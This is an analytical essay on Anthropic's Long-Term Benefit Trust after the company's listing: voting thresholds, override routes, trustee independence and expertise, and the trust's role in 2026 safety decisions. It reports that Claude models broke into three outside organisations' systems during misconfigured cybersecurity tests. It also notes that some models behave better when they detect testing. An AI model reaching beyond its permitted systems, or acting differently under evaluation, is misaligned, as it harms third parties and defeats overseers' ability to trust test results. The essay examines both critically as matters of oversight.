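Libnanews reports that the listed company has separate conditions for changing Class T rights, but does not say what they are. The founders' 50.1 percent applies to general matters, so it may not be enough to change those rights. That may be why Mowshowitz's reading also relies on the employees' Class E votes. He explains in thezvi that these votes depend almost entirely on how many shares the employees have pledged to charity. His reading makes sense if changing the trust is one of the limited matters on which Class E votes, because the employees could then help the founders reach a threshold they cannot reach alone.

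The Financial Times put that threshold at 85 percent in September 2026, the same as in the old charter. Anthropic may have kept the number for the listed company, or the report may describe the rule that the listing replaced. Even if Anthropic kept the number, the threshold's effect depends on whose votes count toward it.

The founders' ordinary shares add to what they have through Founder LLC. After the sale each founder kept about 3.2 percent of Class A, or roughly 22 percent between them, according to Astera's *Сооснователи Anthropic планируют продать часть акций при выходе на биржу*, a Russian report that draws on TechCrunch. All Class A shares together carry 49.9 percent of the general vote. The founders' total is therefore:

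50.1 + (0.22 × 49.9) = 61.1 percent

Astera gives the total as 51.1 percent, which looks like a misprint. The founders do not have to vote their own shares the way Founder LLC votes, so they have 61.1 percent only when all seven agree.

Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent, matter to the calculation because their holdings are large. Financial Express puts Amazon's at 1.92 billion shares and Alphabet's at 1.79 billion, or 34 and 32 percent of all non-voting stock, which implies about 5.6 billion non-voting shares. The founders' holdings of about 1.7 billion imply about 7.6 billion Class A shares. The next table uses these estimates and leaves out Class E, because its weight on limited matters could change every figure.

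| Stock that counts toward the 85% | Founders' votes | Amazon and Google's votes | Who could block a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A only | 22% | 0% | The founders together |
| Classes A and N | 13% | 28% | Amazon and Google together |
| Classes A and F | 61% | 0% | Founder LLC alone |
| Classes A, N and F | 56% | 14% | Founder LLC alone |

Other holders could also block a change if enough of them objected. If only Class A votes, that would take just over 15 percent of Class A shares. If Class F counts as well, it would take just over 30 percent of Class A, because Class A then carries only half the votes.

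Amazon and Google cannot vote, so they cannot protect the trust from an override. If they could vote and the founders had no special share, the two companies could together block one. Founder LLC's share has a larger effect. If it counts toward the 85 percent, no group of investors can change the trust against the founders' wishes, and the investors who held Fried and Reiter's "kill switch" before the listing can no longer use it by themselves.

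The founders couldn't use it by themselves either. Starting from 61.1 percent, they would need another 23.9 points, or about 61 percent of the Class A votes in other hands. In practice they might need more. The old charter measured its threshold against all the stock in existence, so an unvoted share counted against the change, and small investors in listed companies often don't vote. If a quarter of the other Class A shares went unvoted under the same rule, the founders would need about 82 percent of the rest.

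Employees' ordinary shares might not supply that many votes. Hill, a marketplace for private-company shares, estimated that 598 employees other than the founders could each hold at least $100 million in Anthropic equity after the listing. At the $83 offering price, that is at least 720 million shares, or a little under 5 percent of the general vote if all were Class A. The true figure for all employees is surely higher, but it would have to be about five times as high to reach 85 percent.

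If Mowshowitz is right, either Class E carries many votes on this matter or the threshold is lower than 85 percent. If the threshold were two thirds, the founders would need less than six more percentage points, which employees might well supply. He was also describing the October prospectus, which Anthropic revised before the listing. His reading is plausible, but whether the trust is easy to overrule depends on the number of Class E votes.

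### Delaware's class-vote rule

Delaware law gives the trust some protection that doesn't depend on the threshold. If a charter amendment would weaken the special rights of a class of stock, the holders of that class vote on it separately, even if they have no vote on other amendments. The trust holds the only Class T share, so the trustees could normally veto any amendment that took away their power to elect directors, even if every other stockholder supported it.

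This makes the old override harder to understand, since it was meant to work without the trustees' consent. The charter may have let a large enough stockholder vote end the trust's rights directly, without an amendment. Or a contract may have obliged the trustees to vote for any change that reached the threshold. One commenter on Stein-Perlman's post noticed that the Voting Agreement, another private contract, could apparently cover Class T stock.

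Stein-Perlman found a passage in the charter that seemed to make the trust almost impossible to remove. As he read it, Class T stock lasted until the trust chose to convert it, and Anthropic could not weaken the trust's position while the stock existed. He called this reading crazy because it conflicted with the article on amendments, and he suspected that he had misunderstood something. The class-vote rule makes his reading more plausible, because Delaware law requires the trustees' consent by default and lawyers have to write in any override.

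The wording of that exception therefore matters as much as the percentage in it. The trustees can veto any amendment that harms the trust unless the new charter has a valid exception, in which case a vote of founders and employees might be enough to pass it.

### Getting rid of the trust through a merger

The class-vote rule covers amendments, but Delaware courts have held that a merger can remove a class's special rights without a separate vote of that class, unless the charter clearly requires one. Without such a requirement, Anthropic could set up a subsidiary with the same charter but no Class T stock, merge into it, and give every investor the same number of new shares. The business would carry on as before, but the trust could no longer elect directors.

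A merger of this kind normally needs the approval of the board and then of a majority of the voting stock. Founder LLC already has that majority, so the board would be the only real obstacle. The three directors elected by the stockholders would need one of the four Class T directors to vote with them. The director in the shared seat would be the obvious one to ask, because the trustees cannot remove that director alone.

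A well-drafted charter can prevent this. Some companies require a class's approval for any change to its rights, whether by amendment, merger or some other transaction. Others use a "no impairment" clause, which NVCA's *Amended and Restated Certificate of Incorporation*, a model charter for venture investments, describes as a general ban on circumventing the charter's specific terms. Listing the covered transactions is safer for the trust, because a general ban leaves more room to argue in court about what counts as circumvention.

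Anthropic's old charter had several protections for the trust, which Stein-Perlman thought looked like a real attempt to give it some independence. One required advance notice of a sale of stock carrying at least half the votes. He found the notice period was only five calendar days and wished the requirement applied to sales of 2 percent. Five days would be enough for trustees to remove a director who favoured the deal. But if they had no replacement ready, the board could split three to three, leaving the chief executive to break the tie.

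Reincorporating in another state could raise the same difficulty as a merger, because the company can adopt a new charter under that state's law. The trust's protections would therefore need to cover such a move. The Legal 500 mentions that Atlas Energy Solutions, a listed company, had recently asked its stockholders to let it leave Delaware for Texas because of the risk of lawsuits.

The founders would probably face lawsuits if they tried any of this. The Legal 500 describes recent cases against Cloudflare and Meta over changes that would preserve their founders' control, and predicts a lawsuit after any step that affects a founder's control of a Delaware company. The trust is a stockholder, so it could sue to protect its share. A lawsuit might give the trustees time to choose new directors, even if the trust eventually lost.

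### If the founders' share or the trust's share goes away

The founders' Class F share has no fixed end date. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition period begins, after which Anthropic takes back the Class F and Class E shares without payment, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. For this to happen, five of the seven founders would have to leave Founder LLC or stop qualifying, and the process would then take about a year and a half. CNA's report suggests that selling too many shares would also disqualify a founder. Dissolving Founder LLC could end the arrangement too.

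If the founders left and the special share classes held by founders and employees were gone, the trust would keep its right to elect Class T directors, and Class A holders would decide the other seats and all general matters. Founders and employees may be able to overrule the trust today, and dangerously easily. If so, the trust would be much more secure without their special classes. If the rule then required 85 percent of all Class A shares, an override could become practically impossible, because too many holders would fail to vote for investors to reach that threshold except in rare cases.

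Anthropic has also planned for the end of Class T stock, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change", as KSL quotes the filing. If somebody not bound by Anthropic's mission acquired the trust's share, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. This protection is weak because directors have latitude in balancing that purpose against profit. Unless Anthropic's charter sets a stricter requirement, an ordinary majority of the voting stock could also approve a board proposal to drop the purpose.

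If the trust lost its share while Founder LLC kept its own, shareholders would presumably elect the Class T directors in the general vote, unless the charter gives those seats to another body. The founders have 50.1 percent of that vote, so the seven of them, most of whom work for the company, could then choose its entire board. This gives them, but not ordinary investors, a reason to want an override.

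### Whether anyone should have an override

The best reason to have an override is that trustees can also misuse their power or make mistakes. According to Weinberg and Pau, the trust had only three trustees in August 2026. If a simple majority is enough, two people could have chosen new trustees who agreed with them and then replaced most of Anthropic's directors. They might have done it on behalf of a government or a competitor, or because of a sincere but foolish belief about AI. Without an override, others could have challenged them only by suing, and only if the trustees had broken the Trust Agreement.

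The designers' own reason for allowing changes without the trustees' consent is that a new arrangement may need correcting. A rule that made sense in 2023 may be harmful once governments regulate AI differently. Trustees could agree to correct it, but the trust might have no trustees left, or they might refuse because the correction would reduce their own power.

However, the people best placed to use an override are among those the trust exists to check. Most of the founders are executives whose decisions the trust's directors supervise. The founders would be most tempted to remove the trustees when a safety measure was expensive, which is when the public most needs the trustees to stay. And as Stein-Perlman argued, the founders never need to use the override if the trustees avoid provoking them.

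The founders' defenders could point out that the founders have pledged 80 percent of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times, and may care about the mission more than any investor does. The employees' votes also depend on shares that employees have promised to give away. But people who give away a fortune can still want it to be large. The founders also believe in their own plans for AI, and people who believe in a plan are often bad judges of whether it has become dangerous.

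The old rules for changing the trust were better than the new ones, if Mowshowitz has read the new ones correctly. Under the old rules, any change needed a majority of the board and, in separate votes, the consent of founders, early investors and later investors, who had different reasons to object. The new rules would let founders and employees jointly override the trust, though they work together and would both suffer if a flagship model were late.

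Anthropic could deal with a rogue trustee without letting anyone abolish the trust. A court could have the power to remove a trustee for serious misconduct, and the existing right to enforce the Trust Agreement may already partly allow this. For unforeseen problems, the company could keep an override but require several months' public notice before it took effect. The delay would leave time to fix a badly written rule and would stop the founders from removing the trustees during a dispute about a release.

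## How independent the trustees are

A rule against removing the trustees during a dispute would do little good if they never started one. They might avoid disputes because they have something to lose, or because the company's executives helped choose agreeable people. They might also see no reason for a dispute if they know only what the company tells them or can't judge what they read. A trustee's independence depends on her finances, how she was chosen, her sources of information and her expertise.

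### Nine trustees in just over three years

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search, and Anthropic introduced them in September 2023. Only one of them, Neil Buddy Shah, was still serving when the company went public.

| Trustee | Background | Served | Reason for leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Head of RAND, a policy research organisation | 2023 to December 2023 | To avoid possible conflicts with RAND's policy work |
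| Paul Christiano | Founder of the Alignment Research Center | 2023 to April 2024 | To head AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute |
| Kanika Bahl | Head of Evidence Action, a development charity | 2023 to January 2026 | End of term |
| Zach Robinson | Interim head of Effective Ventures US, later head of the Centre for Effective Altruism | 2023 to January 2026 | End of term |
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | Since 2023 | Still serving |
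| Richard Fontaine | Head of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank | Since June 2025 | Still serving |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Former California Supreme Court justice, then head of the Carnegie Endowment | January to August 2026 | To become an Anthropic executive |
| Ben Bernanke | Economist and former chair of the Federal Reserve | Since July 2026 | Still serving |
| Christopher Stubbs | Astrophysicist and former dean of science at Harvard | Since October 2026 | Still serving |

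Anthropic's reasons for the first two trustee departures appear in a comment on *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. Anthropic (2026) said only that Bahl and Robinson had "concluded their terms".

The trust has not had five trustees since Matheny left. It had only three for about 22 of the 35 months between then and the listing. When the trustees were Shah, Fontaine and Bernanke, Kingston wondered whether a supermajority of investors had reduced the trust's size. That seems unlikely, because Asianet Newsable's *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust* had reported in July that the company planned to add a fifth trustee, and Stubbs's appointment in October still left a seat open.

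Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy 34 days after announcing that Bahl and Robinson had left the trust and Cuéllar had joined. Unless the board consulted the trustees about the rewrite well before January, it was consulting three people, one of whom had been a trustee for about a month.

### Money

The trustees do not get richer when Anthropic's share price rises. When it announced Bernanke's appointment, Anthropic said that trustees own none of its equity, take no share of its profits, and receive pay "only for their time and service". According to HeadTopics, the trust also can't sell its Class T share. This makes the trustees more financially independent than most of the people they deal with at the company, many of whom could lose a lot of money from a badly timed delay.

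Anthropic's announcement of Bernanke's appointment gives no figure for the pay. A flat fee gives a trustee no reason to prefer releasing a model to delaying it. It may give her a reason to want another term, especially if the fee is large compared with her other income, though Bernanke presumably doesn't need the money.

The trustees' legal costs matter more than their pay. Large investors may be able to sue them, and the trustees might want to sue over a merger that removed their powers. If they had to ask Anthropic's executives for the money each time, the executives could decide whether the trustees could afford to oppose them. A budget fixed in advance and a binding promise to cover the trustees' legal costs would prevent that.

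Anthropic's stock market listing makes it slightly harder to guarantee that trustees hold no equity in the company. Index funds buy shares in large listed companies, so a trustee could now acquire a small interest in Anthropic through an ordinary retirement account. Amazon and Alphabet each own about a tenth of Anthropic, so a trustee with stock in either also has an indirect stake. These holdings would rarely be large enough to influence a trustee, but the trust could easily require trustees to disclose them.

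Charitable money could be a bigger problem. The founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, which would be about $113 billion from their Anthropic shares alone at the offering price. Kahn reports that the company is also putting 5 percent of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, which will donate to philanthropic organisations. Those shares are worth more than $50 billion on the share counts estimated earlier. Many of the trust's members so far have come from non-profit organisations, and Shah and Fontaine each still run one. A trustee with no equity could therefore lead an organisation that hopes for a grant from the fund or from one of Anthropic's founders.

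The hope of such a grant could make a trustee more cautious even if no one offered one. The trust could deal with this by barring trustees' organisations from taking money from the company, its founders or the fund during the trustee's term and for some years afterwards. Matheny's resignation is an encouraging precedent because he left to prevent conflicts with RAND's work before any had become public.

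### From trustee to executive

Cuéllar's departure is the clearest evidence that a trustee can have something to gain from Anthropic without owning any of it. When he joined the trust on 21 January 2026, he planned to return to Stanford University in July. On 4 August, after he had been a trustee for 195 days, Anthropic named him its first chief global affairs officer, in charge of its relations with governments. He reports to Daniela Amodei, the company's president, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuellar as first global affairs chief*.

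In April 2026, when the trust elected Vas Narasimhan to the board, Cuéllar was one of only three trustees. Sixteen weeks later, Cuéllar had a job under the executives Narasimhan supervises. There is no public sign that Cuéllar had discussed the job by April or that he was lenient toward the company as a trustee. He was an obvious candidate, since Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court and needed somebody who could talk to both parties. He might also defend the trust inside the company.

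His move still matters to the remaining trustees because they now know that a seat on the trust can lead to a senior job at Anthropic. A trustee who would like such a job has reason to stay on good terms with the people who could offer it. Other professions require a waiting period. For example, an American accounting firm generally can't audit a listed company if the company's chief executive or finance chief worked on the company's audit for that firm within the past year. The trust evidently had no similar rule for its members, or waived it for Cuéllar. Even a one-year wait would make it harder for an executive to reward a helpful trustee, and would protect honest trustees from suspicion.

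### Selection

Anthropic's executives have no vote on who becomes a trustee. The sitting trustees choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic", according to the company's announcement of Fontaine's appointment. Anthropic's 2023 announcement mentioned only a vote of the trustees, but Morley and colleagues described the duty to consult that same year, so it was probably not added later. The unpublished Trust Agreement may contain further rules about how trustees are chosen, as loops points out.

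Consultation can influence who becomes a trustee without anyone using a veto. Suppose the trustees have a shortlist of ten people, two of whom have publicly called for AI companies to stop training larger models. The chief executive says he would find those two difficult to work with. The trustees could still elect either of them, but they need the company's cooperation and have eight other good candidates, so they will probably pick one of the eight. If this happens with every vacancy, the trust will end up with able, honest people who have never given the executives much trouble.

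Candidates also get to know the company before they join. Fontaine said his conversations with Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and the trust's team had made clear to him that Anthropic took the risks seriously. Candidates have good reason to meet the people they will oversee, but those who come away unimpressed are less likely to accept a seat, so the process favours people who already think well of the leadership. One of the Amodeis has publicly praised each of the four trustees appointed since 2023, which suggests that the consultations went smoothly.

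The one-year terms could also make trustees cautious. If Anthropic wanted to be rid of a critic, it would not need to find fault with her, because the other trustees could decline to re-elect her. When the trust had three members, two of them could have done this. Federal Reserve governors, by contrast, serve 14-year terms and cannot be reappointed after a full term, so they have little to gain by pleasing whoever makes the next appointment.

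Defenders of the trust can reply that a trustee's re-election is decided by the other trustees, and that the duty to consult the company, as Anthropic words it, applies only to new trustees. An executive who wanted to remove a critic would have to persuade the critic's fellow trustees, who also have no equity and might resent being asked. Short terms also let the trust drop someone who has grown too close to the company. The reply is good as long as most of the trustees are independent. If most of them already defer to the executives, they can re-elect each other and vote out a critic.

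The trust's history shows no sign that trustees have been forced out. Shah has served for more than three years, and Bahl and Robinson each served for more than two, so their fellow trustees must have renewed their terms more than once if the one-year rule applied throughout. Bahl and Robinson both spoke warmly of Anthropic's leaders when they left. That is some evidence against a quarrel, but people who leave prestigious posts are usually polite, and an outsider could not tell whether a trustee left because she had lost her colleagues' support or because she was tired of the work.

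A single, non-renewable term of perhaps five years would be safer than the present arrangement because trustees would not have to worry about re-election. They would still need a way to remove a colleague for misconduct. The change would also slow turnover. At the listing, Bernanke had been a trustee for about four months and Stubbs for about four weeks, so half the trust was still learning how Anthropic worked.

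### Information

The trustees get most of their information about Anthropic's models from Anthropic. When it announced the appointments of Fontaine, Cuéllar and Bernanke, the company mentioned no technical advisers or testers working for the trust. Fontaine's reference to a trust "team" could mean staff, or just the other trustees. The trustees also have other jobs. Shah and Fontaine each run an organisation, Stubbs is a professor, and Bernanke has a post at the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute.

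A part-time trustee without staff can read a report carefully and ask good questions, but she can't easily find out what the report left out. Suppose Anthropic's researchers tried six ways of getting a model to help with a cyberattack and wrote up the four that produced clear results. She might notice that the evidence was thin, but she would need somebody with access to the model to try the other two. The outside reviewers the trustees can call in might not have that access either.

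Some trustees have sources of information outside Anthropic. Fontaine's think tank studies national security, and Stubbs belongs to JASON, an independent group of scientists who advise the American government on defence and technology. These connections could help them judge Anthropic's claims about foreign governments or the state of a scientific field, but are much less useful for checking its claims about a model that nobody outside the company has used.

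The trustees also advise the company's board and leadership as well as overseeing them. Anthropic said Bernanke would contribute to its economic research and other work. This gives him a chance to meet researchers and hear things that never reach a formal report. It could also make him less willing to criticise, since people find it hard to condemn a decision they helped to shape. The risk seems small for a study of how AI affects employment, but it would be serious if a trustee helped plan a model's release and later had to judge whether it was reckless.

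The simplest remedy, which critics have already proposed, is to give the trust a small staff of its own. Anthropic could easily afford one. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, reports that the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $7.6 million an hour. A staff costing $10 million a year would use roughly 80 minutes of that revenue. The same review says that Anthropic is willing to accept embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside the company. If those testers also reported to the trustees, the trust would have a source of information that the executives did not control.

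### Expertise

Anthropic said in its prospectus that it intended the trustees to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, the same four fields it had named in 2023. Among the trustees at the time of the listing, Fontaine covers national security, Bernanke public policy and Shah social enterprise, but it is harder to say who covers AI safety.

Christiano was the last trustee with a background in technical AI safety research. He had helped develop the method of training models on human judgements, with Dario Amodei among his co-authors, and then founded an alignment research organisation. Stein-Perlman also counted Matheny as an AI safety expert, though Matheny had come to the subject mainly through security and research policy. In a comment that Kingston quotes, Stein-Perlman called it "maybe quite concerning" if the trust had lost both and not replaced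 them with other safety experts.

Cuéllar came closest to filling the gap. He helped lead a working group on advanced AI models in California, and Business Standard reports that a 2025 study he co-led informed a state law requiring large developers to report safety incidents. Knowing how to regulate AI companies is valuable, but it is different from knowing how to test a model, and in any case he now works for Anthropic.

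Christiano left the trust six months before Anthropic first promised, in October 2024, to send the trustees formal reports on its models. Judging by the trustees' published biographies, no technical AI safety specialist has served on the trust while the company was required to send it those reports.

Stubbs partly closes the gap. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* describes him as an experimental physicist, and his best-known work showed that the universe's expansion is speeding up, which few of his colleagues had expected. He uses AI tools in his research every day and has written about whether other scientists can reproduce AI-assisted research when a model gives different answers to the same question. Someone with that training will ask how often Anthropic repeated a test and how large the errors might be, but he may be less likely to know which dangerous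 behaviours the company should have tested for.

### Generalists or specialists

The case for generalists starts with the trustees' main job, choosing directors. Someone who has run a large organisation knows how executives present bad news, and can judge whether a prospective director would stand up to them. Many of the hardest questions facing Anthropic are also political or economic. In 2026 the Pentagon blacklisted its technology, and the government temporarily stopped it from selling its most powerful models to foreigners. Fontaine is better prepared for disputes like these than most AI researchers.

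It is also hard to keep AI safety specialists independent. Many of the people who understand AI safety best work for AI companies, for the governments that regulate them, or for organisations that depend on either. Both specialists Stein-Perlman named left the trust within eight months of its announcement, one to avoid a possible conflict of interest and the other to take a government job. A trustee from the same small field as the founders may also be an old colleague of theirs, as Christiano was.

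Experts also make mistakes in their own fields. Bernanke had spent much of his career studying banking crises when he told Congress in March 2007 that the trouble in risky mortgages seemed "likely to be contained". If a trust had one AI expert and four members who deferred to her, her mistakes could easily become the trust's.

Good judgement can't make up for a lack of specialists on a trust. Some AI models behave better when they can tell that they are being tested. A generalist might read that a new model behaved safely in 98 percent of tests and feel reassured, while a specialist would ask how often the model had recognised that it was being tested. The generalist could miss this question without being timid or trusting the executives too much, because she wouldn't know to ask it.

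Outside experts can't fully make up for gaps in the trustees' knowledge of AI safety, because the trustees have to decide when to call them in and which of them to approve. The trustees also have to choose directors who understand AI safety, and people who know little about a field often mistake a famous name for a sound researcher. Kingston thought the trust, when made up of Shah, Fontaine and Bernanke, represented foreign policy and economic disruption well but was weaker on the danger that people might lose control of AI systems. He credited Bernanke with endorsing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about that danger. Taking the danger seriously helps, but it doesn't enable a trustee to find a flaw in a test. A week after Stubbs's appointment, Mowshowitz wrote in thezvi that he doubted the trust was an AI safety body.

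A trust of five can include both kinds of member. Four generalists could handle the directors, the politics and the economics, and one specialist could tell them which parts of a Risk Report to worry about. The specialist could come from a university rather than a leading AI company, since university researchers study how to test models and how those tests fail. A recently retired researcher would have fewer grants and job prospects to protect. Anthropic's trustees had an empty seat when the company listed, and could have offered it to someone like that.

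## What the trust is known to have done

The trustees elect directors and advise Anthropic's leaders. CNA reported in October 2026 that this includes advice on major decisions about AI risk. The public learns which directors the trustees elect, but Anthropic's safety policy does not require it to publish their advice. Several of the company's biggest safety decisions in 2026 were obvious matters for the trustees to advise on.

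### The end of the pause pledge

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opened with a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptably low. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced this with narrower promises about highly capable models. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model has strong protections that Anthropic can't yet match. Neither promise applies if even one competitor builds such a model without strong protections, which is when the old pledge would have been hardest to keep.

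Anthropic blamed ambiguous tests, politics, and the limits of what one company can do. It said its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that they were safe, but passing didn't show that they were dangerous either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials finished. It also said that the federal government had turned against regulation, and that RAND had judged security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

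In the CNN report *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*, Duffy and Eadicicco (2026) noted that the Pentagon was threatening that same week to cancel a $200 million contract unless Anthropic rolled back its safeguards. They wrote that it was unclear whether the two events were connected.

The board had to consult the trustees before approving the rewrite. Anthropic had earlier cited this requirement as a safeguard for its commitments. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says the company dropped a commitment to set out detailed warning signs for the next safety level. It quotes an Anthropic spokesperson who denied that the policy could "be updated at any time" and cited the board's duty to consult the trust.

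The rewrite was the hardest test of that assurance, and the public can't tell how the consultation went. In its announcement, Anthropic explains its reasons at length but doesn't mention the trust. The company's change log, as usual, leaves out the trustees' views, and it doesn't give the date they saw a draft.

The board could have approved the new version without the vote of any director the trust had elected, so its approval doesn't show what those directors thought. Chris Liddell joined the board 11 days before the new version took effect. If the board voted before he arrived, the trust had elected only two of the five directors. If it voted afterwards, and he was the trust's choice, the trust had elected three of the six, and the chief executive could probably have broken a tie.

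Two other changes might reflect the trustees' influence. The version that ended the pledge also gave them their veto over arguments from marginal risk, and two months later Anthropic let them request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Trustees who were uneasy about losing the pledge might well have asked for both. But the changes could also have come from safety staff, or from executives who wanted the policy to look stronger before a share sale. In its change log, Anthropic credits readers with noticing the unclear wording that version 3.1 corrected, but it credits nobody for the trustees' new powers.

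People outside the trust argued about the rewrite. Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if competitors made no similar ones, but he accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression of a firmer promise. One commenter replied that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another thought people had chosen careers because of the pledge. A third was astonished that critics had not mentioned the fortunes that Dario Amodei and, through marriage, Karnofsky stood to make from the listing.

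The trustees could have helped settle this argument. They had no stock and, if the board followed its own rule, had seen the draft. If they had publicly supported the rewrite and explained why, the rewrite would have been harder to dismiss as a commercial decision.

### The limited release of Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. An unnamed source told the Financial Times that trustees had encouraged this limited release. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, reports that the company had initially considered the model too dangerous to release. Anthropic first released a model of this class to the public on 9 June.

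Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) was in force until 29 April, when version 3.2 replaced it. Under both, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided how to release a model. The trustees' veto was unlikely to apply, because Anthropic was holding the model back rather than using its competitors' conduct to justify going ahead. Anthropic didn't have to brief the trustees regularly until version 3.2, but its change log describes that version as formalising the briefings, which suggests they had already begun.

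If the source is right, the trustees had influence that the written policy did not give them. That supports the defenders' view that the trust works partly through conversation, as well as through its formal powers.

But one unnamed source is weak support for such an important claim. Readers can't tell whether the person heard the trustees' advice directly, or had an interest in making the trust look active. "Encouraged" could also mean that the trustees talked reluctant executives out of a general release, which would show that they can restrain the company, or only that they praised a plan the executives already had.

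The decision's cost to stockholders is also unclear. Anthropic gave up some sales for roughly two months, but a model with a reputation for being too powerful to sell may attract more customers once it goes on sale. The trustees may therefore have recommended something that investors didn't much mind.

### Breaches during tests, and the pauses that followed

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic had set up the tests incorrectly and that the breaches dated back to April. In a post at the end of August, Anthropic wrote that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests. For several weeks it had also paused the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results.

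Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) called for the trustees' regular briefings to cover both the breaches and the pauses, but set no deadline for giving a briefing. Anthropic's next Risk Report also had to discuss any important departures from the protections the company had described earlier. The trustees therefore had a right to learn about the breaches eventually, but not to be asked whether to pause or when to start again.

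These rules don't show when the trustees actually heard, or what they advised. A trustee might have called the chief executive the same day, so the case is not evidence that the trustees were silent or passive.

Anthropic named Cuéllar an executive five days after disclosing the breaches, so he was almost certainly discussing a job with Anthropic in late July. At the time, he was one of only four trustees who could have pressed the company about what had gone wrong.

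Anthropic made a more expensive decision after its listing. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. Amodei announced the pause on 30 November, 11 days after the shares began trading. The pause is evidence against the suspicion that a listed Anthropic would always put sales first.

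The pause is much weaker evidence about the trust. Anthropic had already written in version 3.4 of the policy that it would strongly consider a pause even when none of its promises required one, and the executives can order one without the trustees. If Amodei wanted the pause, it doesn't show whether the trustees could have forced one on him. If he resisted and they persuaded him, it would be the best example yet of the trust working, but the public would have seen the same decision either way.

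### Outside evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Amodei called on the AI industry to control the pace of its progress. Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company, whatever its competitors did. According to thezvi, the prospectus makes clear that Anthropic will take the other steps Amodei proposed only if the rest of the industry does too.

The safety policy in force had no rule about embedded evaluators, so Anthropic could make this commitment without consulting the trustees. It would have to consult them before writing the commitment into the policy, and would need their approval to use the same people as outside reviewers of a Risk Report. A trustee may still have suggested the idea.

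The details may eventually indicate how much the trustees shaped the arrangement. If they had a large part in designing it, they would probably have asked for the evaluators to report to them as well as to the executives. A plan in which evaluators report only to management would suggest that the trustees had little influence on it, or didn't see how useful it could be to them.

### Why private advice leaves so little evidence

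Suppose a trustee learns that Anthropic plans to release a model in June, and she calls the chief executive to ask him to wait until August. If he agrees, the company announces an August release, and nobody outside hears of the June plan. If she fails to persuade him, the company announces a June release. In both cases the public sees only a release date and can't tell from it whether she influenced the decision.

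The executives might also abandon a plan because they expect the trustees to oppose it strongly. The trust would then have worked very well without the trustees knowing.

Trustees have good reasons to keep their advice private. Executives are more candid with people who won't repeat what they hear, and a trustee who criticises the company in a newspaper may be told less at her next briefing. Since the listing, a hint from her that an important model had problems could also move the share price and get her into legal difficulty.

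A trustee may also be contractually required to stay quiet. Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop employees, former employees or job candidates from raising safety concerns. The promise doesn't mention trustees, so their freedom to speak depends on the Trust Agreement and anything else they have signed. Anthropic could easily extend the promise to them.

The trustees do have one regular place to address the public, the closing commentary in Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company intends to publish every year. The commentary follows the company's assessment of its own progress. In the foreword, Daniela Amodei writes that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith", and the trustees' commentary deserves the same scepticism. An annual statement comes too late to warn people about an imminent release, but the trustees could use it to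 say which of the year's decisions they had opposed.

### What each side should expect to see

The trust's best-documented actions are its elections of directors, which roughly fits Zvi Mowshowitz's description of a governance body. But while Anthropic has to disclose who sits on its board, it doesn't have to disclose what the trustees advised about a model. Even a trust that spent most of its time on dangerous models would therefore look from outside as though it mainly chose directors.

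Defenders of the trust expect a backstop to be inactive when nothing has gone badly wrong. That explanation was better in 2024 than it is now, because in 2026 Anthropic gave up its main safety promise and its models broke into other organisations' systems. A defender can still say that the executives handled both well enough that the trustees didn't need to intervene, but that is now a claim about particular decisions and needs evidence.

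Zach Stein-Perlman complained in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that the company had not publicly shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. A convincing example would be a costly decision that the executives first resisted and then accepted because of the trustees. The November pause looks costly, but Amodei announced it himself. The trustees reportedly had a part in the Mythos decision, but nobody has established that the executives resisted it. Stein-Perlman's complaint still stands, but it was about what Anthropic had shown publicly, and the trust may have more power than the public evidence shows.

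The record gives less support to Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter's worry about guardians who do too much. In more than three years, Anthropic's trustees have not caused a public crisis like those at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI.

How strongly the trustees' silence suggests agreement depends on how readily they would object in public. Suppose they seriously objected to four decisions and lost each time. If they made one in ten such objections public, the chance of hearing nothing would be 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent. If they made half of them public, it would be about 6 percent. For people who give advice in confidence, one in ten is probably closer to the truth, which would make their silence only slight evidence that they agreed.

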